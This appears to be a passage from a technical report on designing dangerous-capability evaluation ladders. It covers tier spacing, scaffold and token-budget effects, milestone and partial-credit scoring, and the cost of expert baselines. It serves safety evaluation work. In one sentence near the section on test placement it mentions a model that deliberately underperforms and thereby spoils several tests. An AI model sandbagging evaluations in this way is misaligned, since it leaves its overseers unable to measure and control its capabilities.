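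To put these results and others on one scale, a designer can convert scores into doublings of task length. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as it does on a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the rise in doublings is

log₂(odds after / odds before)

GPT-4 Turbo's odds rose from 5:95 to 71:29, a factor of about 47, or 5.5 doublings. The real slope differs between benchmarks, so the conversions below are rough.

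| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original test and Naptime | 5% | 71% | 5.5 |
| One coding scaffold, minimal and full connection to the benchmark | 19.1% | 73.4% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's fine-tuning | 5% | 30% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o, two coding scaffolds | 23.2% | 38.8% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two coding scaffolds | 46% | 60% | 0.8 |
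| Claude Opus 4.5, standard scaffold and Claude Code | 45.9% | 55.4% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4, METR's basic and best scaffolds | 30% | 38% | 0.5 |

### Why the gains differ so much

The quality of the first setup explains most of the contrast. In the second row of the table, which Liu and Han take from an earlier study, the score nearly quadrupled when only the connection to the benchmark improved and the model and scaffold stayed the same. GPT-4's fine-tuning is similar, because the raw model had never learned to follow instructions. METR (2024) found that this fine-tuning added about 26 percentage points on a set of 195 tasks, while METR's later work on scaffolds added only 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

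Where both setups are competent, the gains are much smaller. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best, but a few pairings of model and scaffold stood out. OpenCode scored 14 points higher than a simpler scaffold with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but 9 points lower with one of the Qwen models.

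Newer models may also depend less on their scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, reports a spread of 15.6 points between scaffolds for GPT-4o and only 4.4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second figure mixes two models, though, so the comparison is not clean. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 alone gained 9.5 points on another coding benchmark by moving to Claude Code. The choice of scaffold can therefore still matter for a recent model.

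The type of task matters too, and two analyses seem to contradict each other. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results and the choice of model 2.7%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed a public leaderboard that covers web browsing and scientific work as well as coding. After they accounted for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold achieved the same accuracy for a hundredth of the cost.

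The two results are compatible because *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three good coding scaffolds, while the leaderboard mostly compared one general scaffold with others built for a particular benchmark. A ladder for a dangerous capability probably resembles the leaderboard more, because companies compete to build coding scaffolds but few people openly optimise scaffolds for the tasks on such a ladder. METR similarly suggested in 2024 that easy improvements might remain in areas that OpenAI had not trained for.

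Average scores can also miss a gain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score, and that change could still help an attacker.

### Longer runs and more attempts

Someone who cannot improve a scaffold can still pay for longer runs. Evaluators measure a run in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and usually stop it at a fixed limit. In METR's 2024 experiment the limit made little difference, because the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. But in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), about 8% of the tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

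A larger token budget can move a model far up a ladder. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. That increase in task length is 2.8 doublings, more than five times the half-doubling allowed for measurement error, E, in the insider-threat example.

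Small budgets also understate the trend, because newer models make better use of long runs. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than on the small budget. If capability appeared to double every five months on the small budget, it would double about every three on the large one, and a designer using the small budget would expect 1.2 doublings in six months instead of 1.9. E also grows with each generation, so the designer should use the newest model's value.

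The error is worst for the top tiers. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs scales with the time it takes a human, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. Doubling a task's length therefore multiplies the tokens it needs by about 1.6 to 2. On the insider-threat ladder, tier 5 is five doublings above tier 1, so its tasks would need a budget 11 to 32 times as large. With the same budget for every tier, a model might fail tier 5 only because it ran out of tokens.

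Longer runs do not help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the usual budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The last column below gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Gain, in points | Gain per doubling of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
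| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores barely rose, but the budget also increased little. HealthBench scores barely rose even with a budget 625 times as large. AISI's explanation is that long runs help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. If so, cyber ladders would be especially sensitive to the budget, and ladders that score advice or judgement less so.

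There is also evidence that these gains are limited. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance plateaued as runs got longer, and that extra attempts were of limited use because models often could not tell which of their answers was right. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but more and more slowly. METR gave Opus 4.5 four times its usual budget in Claude Code and saw hardly any change.

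AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and found no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill, so anyone who can pay for the tokens can get this improvement.

Another way to spend the money is to have the model attempt the same task repeatedly. If it succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that on most tasks a model succeeds either every time or never, so the gain is usually smaller in practice.

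### Testing with the best available setup

Evaluators can remove much of this uncertainty before adding any allowance for it. Barnett and Thiergart's standard for misuse is that evaluators must get more out of the model than an attacker could. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task.

METR's routine is a good starting point for choosing the scaffold. METR tries several scaffolds on a small development set, fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs the main tests. It says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

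The development set has to be fairly large. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluation with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. A tier of ten tasks is therefore too small to show which scaffold is best. A cautious evaluator can run two or three scaffolds on the trigger tiers and count a task as solved if the model solves it reliably with any of them.

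Next, the evaluators plot success rate against token budget. They can draw the whole curve from one set of attempts by giving every attempt the largest budget and recording how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. An attempt that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at 10 million and a success at 20 million. If the model is told its budget, it may use tokens more freely than it would with a smaller one, so the curve can understate success at small budgets.

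McFadyen and colleagues have a simple rule for deciding whether the curve has levelled off:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. A small tier can't measure growth that finely. With ten tasks and five attempts at each, a single late success adds 2 points, so evaluators can call the growth weak only if there are no late successes, which may happen by chance.

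If the curve is still rising, the largest budget should reflect what an attacker could afford by the next assessment. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an individual could already pay for much longer ones. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, which lets more people afford expensive attacks without any new invention.

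A large token budget makes it harder to track progress over time, because the best models then solve almost everything. This is partly why AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend. Evaluators can run a ladder with both budgets, using the small one to compare models and the large one to decide whether a model has passed a trigger tier.

### An allowance for later gains

Good testing removes from J the gains that were already available on the test date. Gains from scaffolds and tools that appear later still belong in J. METR's trend mostly leaves them out because METR makes most of its measurements with the same two scaffolds. A designer whose trend is based on scores recorded with the best scaffold of each period has already counted these gains.

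Nobody has good data on how fast scaffolds improve. The best substitute is the spread between competent scaffolds at one time, since a future scaffold might beat today's best by as much as today's best beats a decent rival. The largest such spread in the comparisons above is 1.1 doublings. The gains of 3 to 5.5 doublings started from poor setups or a model without fine-tuning. Widening the buffer to cover those gains would be very wasteful, because a few weeks of work on the test would remove most of the problem.

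An untested budget belongs in E, because an attacker could use it today. In AISI's results, multiplying the budget by 20 added 2.8 doublings of task length, or about 0.65 per doubling of the budget. If attackers can use eight times as many tokens as the evaluators did (three doublings), the test may underestimate the model by a further 1.9 doublings of task length.

| Part of the buffer, for six-month assessments | Tested at an attacker's budget | Tested at an eighth of it |
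|---|---|---|
| Jump from new models | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Better scaffolds and tools | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Growth during the response, R | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary measurement error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Untested budget | 0 | 1.9 |
| Total, in doublings | 6.8 | 8.7 |

The longer runs are cheap compared with widening the buffer. At AISI's prices, five attempts at each of ten tasks, with eight times the budget, would cost at most about $4,000. Widening the buffer by 1.9 doublings would trigger safeguards much earlier, perhaps months before the developer needs them.

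Finally, the developer should reassess old models on a regular schedule, as well as assessing new ones on release. In September, the evaluators of the insider-threat ladder would test the March model twice, once with the March scaffold and once with the best scaffold they can find. Comparing the first result with the one from March shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Ten identical runs on one coding benchmark differed by up to 6 points in a study that Liu and Han cite, so a small rise may be noise. The difference between the two September results is the gain from six months of better scaffolds. If it is more than 1.1 doublings, the developer should raise the allowance and check whether any older model still in use has now passed a trigger tier.

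## What widely spaced tiers leave unseen

The estimates above add up to nearly seven doublings between trigger tiers. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would take about two years to go from one trigger tier to the next. If the ladder had no other tiers, every assessment in those two years would give the same result.

If a model passes one tier and fails the next, the developer knows only that its ability is somewhere between the two. The invented insider-threat ladder has tiers at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 doublings. The March model is between 0 and 1 and the September model between 4 and 5, so the jump was between 3 and 5 doublings. Without the intermediate tiers, the developer would know only that the March model was below 2 and the September model above 4, so the jump could be anything over 2 doublings. The September model might be almost 4 doublings short of the threshold or already past it,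 and the developer would have to prepare for the worse case.

If tiers are w doublings apart and a model climbs m tiers between two assessments, the jump was between (m − 1)w and (m + 1)w doublings. With tiers four doublings apart, a climb of one tier could be a jump of anywhere from almost zero to almost eight doublings. A cautious designer who sets J from measured jumps has to use the upper end of the range, so widely spaced tiers also require a wider safety buffer.

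### How late a change of pace shows up

Suppose capability doubles every three months until April and every six weeks after that. The table shows how many new tiers the latest model passes at each assessment when the tiers are closely spaced and when they are widely spaced.

| Assessment | True position, in doublings | New passes, tiers 0.5 apart | New passes, tiers 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
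| April | 1.7 | 2 | 0 |
| July | 3.7 | 4 | 0 |
| October | 5.7 | 4 | 1 |
| January | 7.7 | 4 | 0 |
| April | 9.7 | 4 | 1 |

On the closely spaced ladder, the change is visible in July, though an evaluator worried about measurement error might wait until October to confirm it. On the widely spaced ladder, the October pass comes nine months after the previous one instead of the usual twelve, a difference that ordinary variation between releases could explain. The next pass, only six months later, is the first clear sign. By then the model is four doublings above where the old pace would have put it.

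### How two Claude models scored at each task length

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, breaks down METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by task length. The model solved almost 60% (±15 percentage points) of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four hours. METR's fitted curve smooths out this drop and gives a time horizon of 59 minutes.

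Claude 3.7 Sonnet's place on a ladder of tiers would depend on where the designer drew the boundaries. METR had 14 tasks between one and four hours long, six of them over two hours. If the pass mark is 50% and there is a boundary at two hours, the model passes the one-to-two-hour tier, where it solves 60% of the eight tasks, and fails the next, where it solves none of the six. If a single tier covers one to four hours, the model solves about a third of the tasks and fails, so its highest pass is the tier below one hour, even though its answers are the same.

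The sharp drop at two hours is weak evidence. A model able to solve 35% of all two-to-four-hour tasks would have an 8% chance of failing all six tasks in a random sample. These six were also unusual because most came from cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had been careful about training on such skills because they are dangerous. If so, the model failed because of weak cybersecurity skills rather than the length of the tasks. Narrow tiers are therefore useful only if they have enough tasks on a consistent subject.

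A single score for the whole suite hides even more. A commenter under the post noted that o3 solved 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. All three would pass a one-tier ladder with a pass mark of 60%, yet METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at about three times o3's, a difference of 1.6 doublings. Another commenter compared Opus 4.5 with the earlier trend separately for each range of task lengths. Judging by eye, the commenter found the model about a month early on tasks of two to four hours, on schedule for four to eight, and three months early for eight to sixteen. The commenter concluded that it was one or two months ahead overall, rather than the four and a half months its fitted horizon suggested.

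A ladder also needs tiers near the model's current level, as results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, reports that the model solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes and 94% of the tasks that take them between 16 minutes and about an hour. The post argues that the first figure adds almost nothing once we know the second.

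If success follows a logistic curve, the information a task gives about where a model falls on the difficulty scale is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 at 50%, 0.06 at 94% and 0.02 at 98%. The 82 shortest tasks, more than a third of METR's suite, therefore give about as much information about Opus 4.6 as six or seven tasks that it solves half the time.

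The same formula shows how precisely a tier can measure models whose horizons are shorter or longer than its tasks. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model scores 80% on a tier two doublings below its horizon and 20% on one two doublings above. At either score, a task gives about two thirds of the maximum information. At four doublings, the scores are 94% and 6%, and a task gives less than a quarter of the maximum. Evaluators who record exact scores, rather than only whether the model passed, can therefore place a model fairly well between tiers four doublings apart, but poorly between tiers eight doublings apart.

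### When smooth progress looks sudden

Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide progress within a single task. This possibility is central to a long dispute over whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with a single example in its prompt. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, but PaLM, a much larger model, later beat chance without a significant change of architecture. If dangerous abilities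 behave like this, a score of zero on a tier doesn't show that success is far away.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring produced most of these jumps. As with the steps of an attack, a model that gets each digit of an L-digit sum right with probability p gets the whole sum right with probability p^L, if the digits are independent. It can therefore improve steadily at the individual steps while its score on the whole task stays near zero. With ten steps, the formula gives:

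| Success at each step | Average steps correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

On a tier of ten such tasks, six successive models would typically solve 0, 0, 0, 1, 3–4 and 6. An evaluator would see no tasks solved for three generations and then a rapid rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden rise became smooth when they counted how much of each answer was wrong instead of requiring an exact match. When they kept the exact-match rule but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Small tests had hidden this because a ten-question test cannot record a success rate between 0% and 10%. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for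 more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete at best. They argued that partial credit would not explain why models suddenly improve at the intermediate steps, and that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no steps. But a multiple-choice score is also all or nothing, which weakens the second objection. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probability that another model family, LaMDA, gave to each option, its jumps disappeared as well.

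Later results support each side on different tasks. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) sampled huge numbers of answers from small models and found consistent improvement that ordinary tests were too coarse to detect. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plotted 19 models on a reasoning benchmark and found scores near zero up to a certain amount of training compute, then a steep rise. A regression on the weaker models accurately predicted how the five best would do at every intermediate step but failed at the last step, which in one part of the benchmark was a simple division. The paper attributes this failure to errors that had accumulated over the earlier steps.

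*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a tipping point once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when it scored two exam-style benchmarks with continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and their scores on an addition task fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training. The second and third studies used small models or simple tasks, so they show that real breaks can occur but not how often they do in the largest models. An October 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still presents the matter as contested.

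A designer can use finer scoring without waiting for the answer. It removes the jumps that come from the scoring rule, so any that remain are more likely to be real. Even if the underlying skill improved smoothly, the danger would not rise gradually. An attack that needs ten steps does its damage only when all ten succeed, so the rise from 3% to 60% in the table is a real rise in danger. The per-step score matters because it starts rising much earlier.

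### Milestones

Evaluators can get this earlier signal from tasks they already have by using the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024. They divide a dangerous task into ordered stages, then run the agent a few times on each stage from a prepared starting state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes these stage-by-stage runs. Multiplying the stages' success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. If an agent passes each of four stages 20% of the time, it completes the task in about one attempt out of 600. Full attempts would almost never show a success, but ten runs at each stage would show about eight successes in total.

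Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how much a developer can conclude when an agent fails every run at every stage. Suppose the agent fails ten runs at each of four stages, and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is no more than 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support that claim for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10. An intruder who fails to reach the next machine often still controls the previous one, so the second figure is the safer guide for the insider-threat ladder.

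Even that calculation assumes that the agent cannot skip a stage or take another route, and that it does no better in real use than from the prepared states. The tests cannot check these assumptions. For example, if one stage requires the agent to exploit a flaw in a login page, an agent that cannot do this may still get in with a password left in a file. The milestone estimate would then be zero even though the true success rate was above zero.

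The milestone method gives less noisy estimates than full attempts do, but Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that it underestimates the true success rate on many real tasks because its assumptions are too restrictive. This error is dangerous because it makes a model look less capable than it is. If a trigger tier relies on milestones, the designer should also run some full attempts and add any shortfall to E.

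### Partial credit

Partial credit is a related technique in which the agent attempts the whole task once and evaluators score how far it got. Some developers have begun exploring it as an early sign of where capabilities are heading, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The gain in resolution can be large. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided 46 long computer tasks into subtasks and scored each run by a weighted average:

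R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

Here rₖ is the score on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. They made 782 runs with 17 models and counted a run as a pass if R was at least 0.95.

| Result | Score R | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |
| Near miss | 0.75 to 0.95 | 90 | 11.5% |
| Other partial progress | 0.05 to 0.75 | 401 | 51.3% |
| Almost nothing | Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

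Pass-or-fail scoring would treat the last three rows alike. The model Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five near misses, including a score of 0.89 on the task "poc-exploit-craft". An evaluator responsible for a cyber ladder would want to know about that score before the next model arrived.

Li and colleagues expect near misses to show progress earlier than full passes do. This is plausible, but models can also earn credit for early steps for years without completing a task. Their measures of partial and full success were only moderately correlated (0.74). A rising partial score is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't predict when the first complete success will come.

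Scoring design can reduce the problem. *OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark of long office tasks, applies about 27 checkpoints per task to the final state of the computer, in no fixed order, so an agent that takes an unexpected route still gets credit. For an attack, evaluators would also need to check the logs, because an intruder may remove traces of intermediate steps. An agent that achieves the final goal has completed the task, even if it missed every checkpoint.

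### Several pass marks on one task

When a test compares a number, such as a running time or a contest score, with a fixed threshold, the number contains more information than the pass or fail result. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) describes a database task whose test times the agent's query, checks the time against a limit and then discards it. On another task, three models always passed, but one made the program 10.9 times faster in its median run, while the other two made it only 1.3 times faster.

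Dong and colleagues tested different thresholds on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that are scored rather than marked pass or fail. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, then counted how many statistically distinct groups each threshold produced among the ten best models in each set.

| Scoring rule | Groups among earlier models | Groups among later models | Earlier models scoring zero on every task |
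|---|---|---|---|
| One bar, at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| One bar, at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Six bars on each task | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the bar distinguished some of the newest models but left nearly all the earlier ones at zero. Using six bars separated models in both sets without adding any tasks. With only 40 tasks, any count above two is uncertain, but the contrast between the second and third rows is clear.

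A designer can do the same with a dangerous capability if the harm has a natural quantity. On the insider-threat ladder, this could be the number of machines an agent reaches, or how long it stays on the network before security software detects it. Many tests have no such quantity. Dong and colleagues found a natural quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, and in none of their samples from three other benchmarks. Extra detail can also add noise. On a set of data-science competitions, pass or fail already separated the best models, and Dong and colleagues' graded score separated those models less well.

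### Where to concentrate the tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how tests at different danger levels affect what a developer learns. Each AI system has a true danger level y. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which some test detects danger, so it can be too low but never too high. A function r(u) gives the sensitivity of the tests at level u, which is higher when there are more or better tests there. If the system has crossed a threshold at y*, the chance that no test reveals it is

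exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

The integral adds up the sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. It excludes tests below the threshold, because passing them cannot prove that the system has crossed it, and tests above the system's level, because the system fails them.

In the illustrations, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is usually 5. The table applies the formula to a system at level 10, using a sensitivity of 2 for good tests and 0.5 for weaker ones. "Almost no tests" means a sensitivity of 0.1.

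| Where the tests are | Crossing missed, good tests | Crossing missed, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| At every level | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Almost none above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| Almost none below level 6 | 0.03% | 12% |
| Almost none above level 6, threshold moved to 8 | 82% | 82% |

The worst arrangement is a set of good tests that stops short of the threshold. The invented insider-threat ladder has this fault. Its highest tier is at 5 doublings and the threshold is at 8, so its results can show that a model is approaching the threshold but not that it has crossed it. A tier just above the threshold would fix this.

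Putting nearly all the tests above level 6 eventually catches most crossings, but later than testing at every level. It also gives the developer almost no information while danger rises from level 0 to level 6. Bova and colleagues warn that decision-makers who see no upward trend may invest too little in the tests, or even cut investment in them and encourage faster progress. If evaluators instead test only near the current level, an estimate that is too low leads them to aim the next tests too low as well, and the errors accumulate. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe danger.

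In the model, r is also zero inside a wide gap between tiers, so the estimate stays at the gap's lower edge while the system improves. Each doubling of real progress adds one doubling to the error, until the system reaches the next tier and the estimate jumps. An evaluator could easily mistake that jump for a sudden advance.

The percentages are illustrative, since Bova and colleagues did not fit them to real tests and say that doing so would be difficult. The formula also overstates the benefit of adding tests. Doubling the sensitivity squares the chance of a miss, so 10% becomes 1%. This assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the danger. If a poor scaffold or a model that deliberately underperforms spoils one test, it will probably spoil the neighbouring ones too. The advice on where to put tests is sound and does not depend on the exact numbers.

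### Anthropic's suggestion of earlier thresholds

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that would trigger less demanding safeguards. The suggestion applies only to its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Because the new thresholds would trigger safeguards, they would have to follow the spacing rule.

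It would matter more for a threshold to be easier to measure than to come earlier. In METR's analyses, estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. A threshold at 1.5 would fall within that range, as the threshold at 2 does, so evaluators would have been just as unsure whether the company had crossed it. Anthropic also had an earlier threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work, but dropped it in the same version after finding it increasingly hard to judge.

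A better candidate would be something evaluators can count, such as the share of a fixed set of real research tasks that a model completes without help. Anthropic could first use it as an intermediate tier that requires no response, then add a required response once results from a few models showed how well it tracks the rate of progress.

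## Choosing the number of tiers and tasks within a budget

Trigger tiers must be a certain distance apart, but a designer can choose how many intermediate tiers to put between them and how many tasks to put in each. Much of the cost is expert time, because experts have to do the tasks before evaluators know how long they take. The ladder in this section is an example for a capability, such as automated AI research, whose difficulty evaluators measure in human time.

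### Where the triggers go

The developer assesses its models every three months. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, capability grows by 0.83 doublings between assessments. The designer allows for twice that growth in case a release is unusually strong. That margin would have covered the steps to o3 (1.0 doubling) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1.2).

| Part of the distance between triggers | Doublings |
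|---|---|
| Largest jump in three months, at twice the trend | 1.67 |
| Better scaffolds | 0.50 |
| Growth during a three-month response | 0.83 |
| Measurement error | 1.00 |
| Total | 4.00 |

Four doublings is a factor of 16, so the trigger tiers contain tasks that take an expert 1, 16 and 256 hours. The capability threshold has to be at least another factor of 16 above the last trigger, so it can be no lower than 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

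### What the human baselines cost

Suppose three tiers have tasks that take an expert 1, 16 and 256 hours, with 20 tasks in each tier. If one expert completes each task once, the total is 20 × (1 + 16 + 256) = 5,460 hours, nearly three years of work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $546,000, 94% of it for the 256-hour tier.

Intermediate tiers cost much less than their number suggests, because nearly all of them are shorter than the top tier.

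| Distance between tiers | Tiers from 1 to 256 hours | Tasks | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16x (triggers only) | 3 | 60 | 5,460 |
| 4x | 5 | 100 | 6,820 |
| 2x | 9 | 180 | 10,220 |
| 1.4x | 17 | 340 | 17,430 |

A tier at every doubling triples the number of tasks but takes less than twice as many hours. In general, if tiers are a factor of k apart and the top one has n tasks of T hours each, the total is close to

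nT × k / (k − 1)

The last factor is 1.07 when k is 16 and only 2 when k is 2. Adding a tier at the top takes far more hours. A 512-hour tier would need 10,240 hours, slightly more than the nine tiers below it combined. A tier at the threshold, which could show that a model had reached the threshold, would need 81,920 hours.

One doubling is a sensible distance between the tiers of this ladder. A model that gains 0.83 doublings a quarter passes a new tier at most assessments. If the only tiers were at the triggers, about four assessments in five would show no change. Spacing the tiers half a doubling apart would add 70% to the hours and draw distinctions smaller than the measurement error.

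The totals leave out failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human baselines for their longer tasks, of which 286 were successful. If failures take as long as successes, the same success rate would raise the total for the three triggers to about 10,700 hours and the total for the nine-tier ladder to about 19,900. People probably fail more often on a task that lasts six weeks.

They also leave out the work of creating the tasks. In a September 2025 interview, AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said this was still the most expensive and difficult part. If every task took 100 hours to create, whatever its length, the three-tier ladder would take 11,460 hours in total and the nine-tier one 28,220, or 2.5 times as many. If longer tasks also take longer to create, which seems likely, the ratio would be closer to the original 1.9.

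### Why 20 tasks in a tier

The number of tasks determines how much of the measurement error comes from chance. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at a tier's level and, as METR found with GPT-5, it solves a third of such tasks every time, a third never, and the rest about half the time. With 20 tasks drawn at random and six runs at each, its average score has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, that error is equivalent to 0.55 doublings of task length.

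Timing only one person on each task adds a little more error. METR estimated that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and averaging over 20 tasks reduces this error to 0.28 doublings. Together the two sources of error give a standard error of about 0.6 doublings. The model's true position is therefore at most 1.0 doubling above the measured one in 95% of cases, and 1.0 doubling is the full allowance in the design.

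The allowance leaves no room for systematic errors, and there is evidence of at least one. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%, or about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings. Timing only successful attempts leaves out the people who would have needed longest, so it underestimates both the length of a task and the horizon of a model that solves it. A designer who times only successful attempts should widen the allowance by about half a doubling.

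Extra money helps most when it buys more tasks. Going from one run per task to six reduces the standard error of the score only from 11 points to 9.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the tier. Adding a second baseline for every task doubles the expert hours and reduces the total error by about 5%. Doubling the number of tasks, with one baseline each, takes the same expert hours and reduces the total error by about 30%, although someone has to create the extra tasks.

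A stricter pass mark also requires more tasks. METR does not report 99% time horizons, partly because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. If each of 20 tasks is run once, a model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score, so evaluators could easily mistake it for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The next table keeps the threshold at 4,096 hours and changes one part of the design at a time. Each row has three trigger tiers and one baseline per task. All rows except the last have 20 tasks per tier.

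| Assumption | Distance, in doublings | Trigger tiers | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 4.0 | 1, 16 and 256 hours | 5,460 |
| Assessments every six months | 5.7 | 2 minutes, 1.6 and 81 hours | 1,640 |
| A six-month response | 4.8 | 11 minutes, 5 and 144 hours | 2,980 |
| Doubling time of seven months | 2.8 | 12, 86 and 594 hours | 13,850 |
| No allowance for an unusual release | 3.2 | 5.7, 51 and 456 hours | 10,250 |
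| 80 tasks per tier, halving the measurement error | 3.5 | 2.8, 32 and 362 hours | 31,750 |

The more cautious designs have cheaper ladders because a wider buffer moves the last trigger down to shorter tasks, which take less time to baseline. However, the developer has to build safeguards sooner. With assessments every six months, the last trigger is 1.67 doublings lower than in the original design, so at the trend rate a model reaches it six months earlier.

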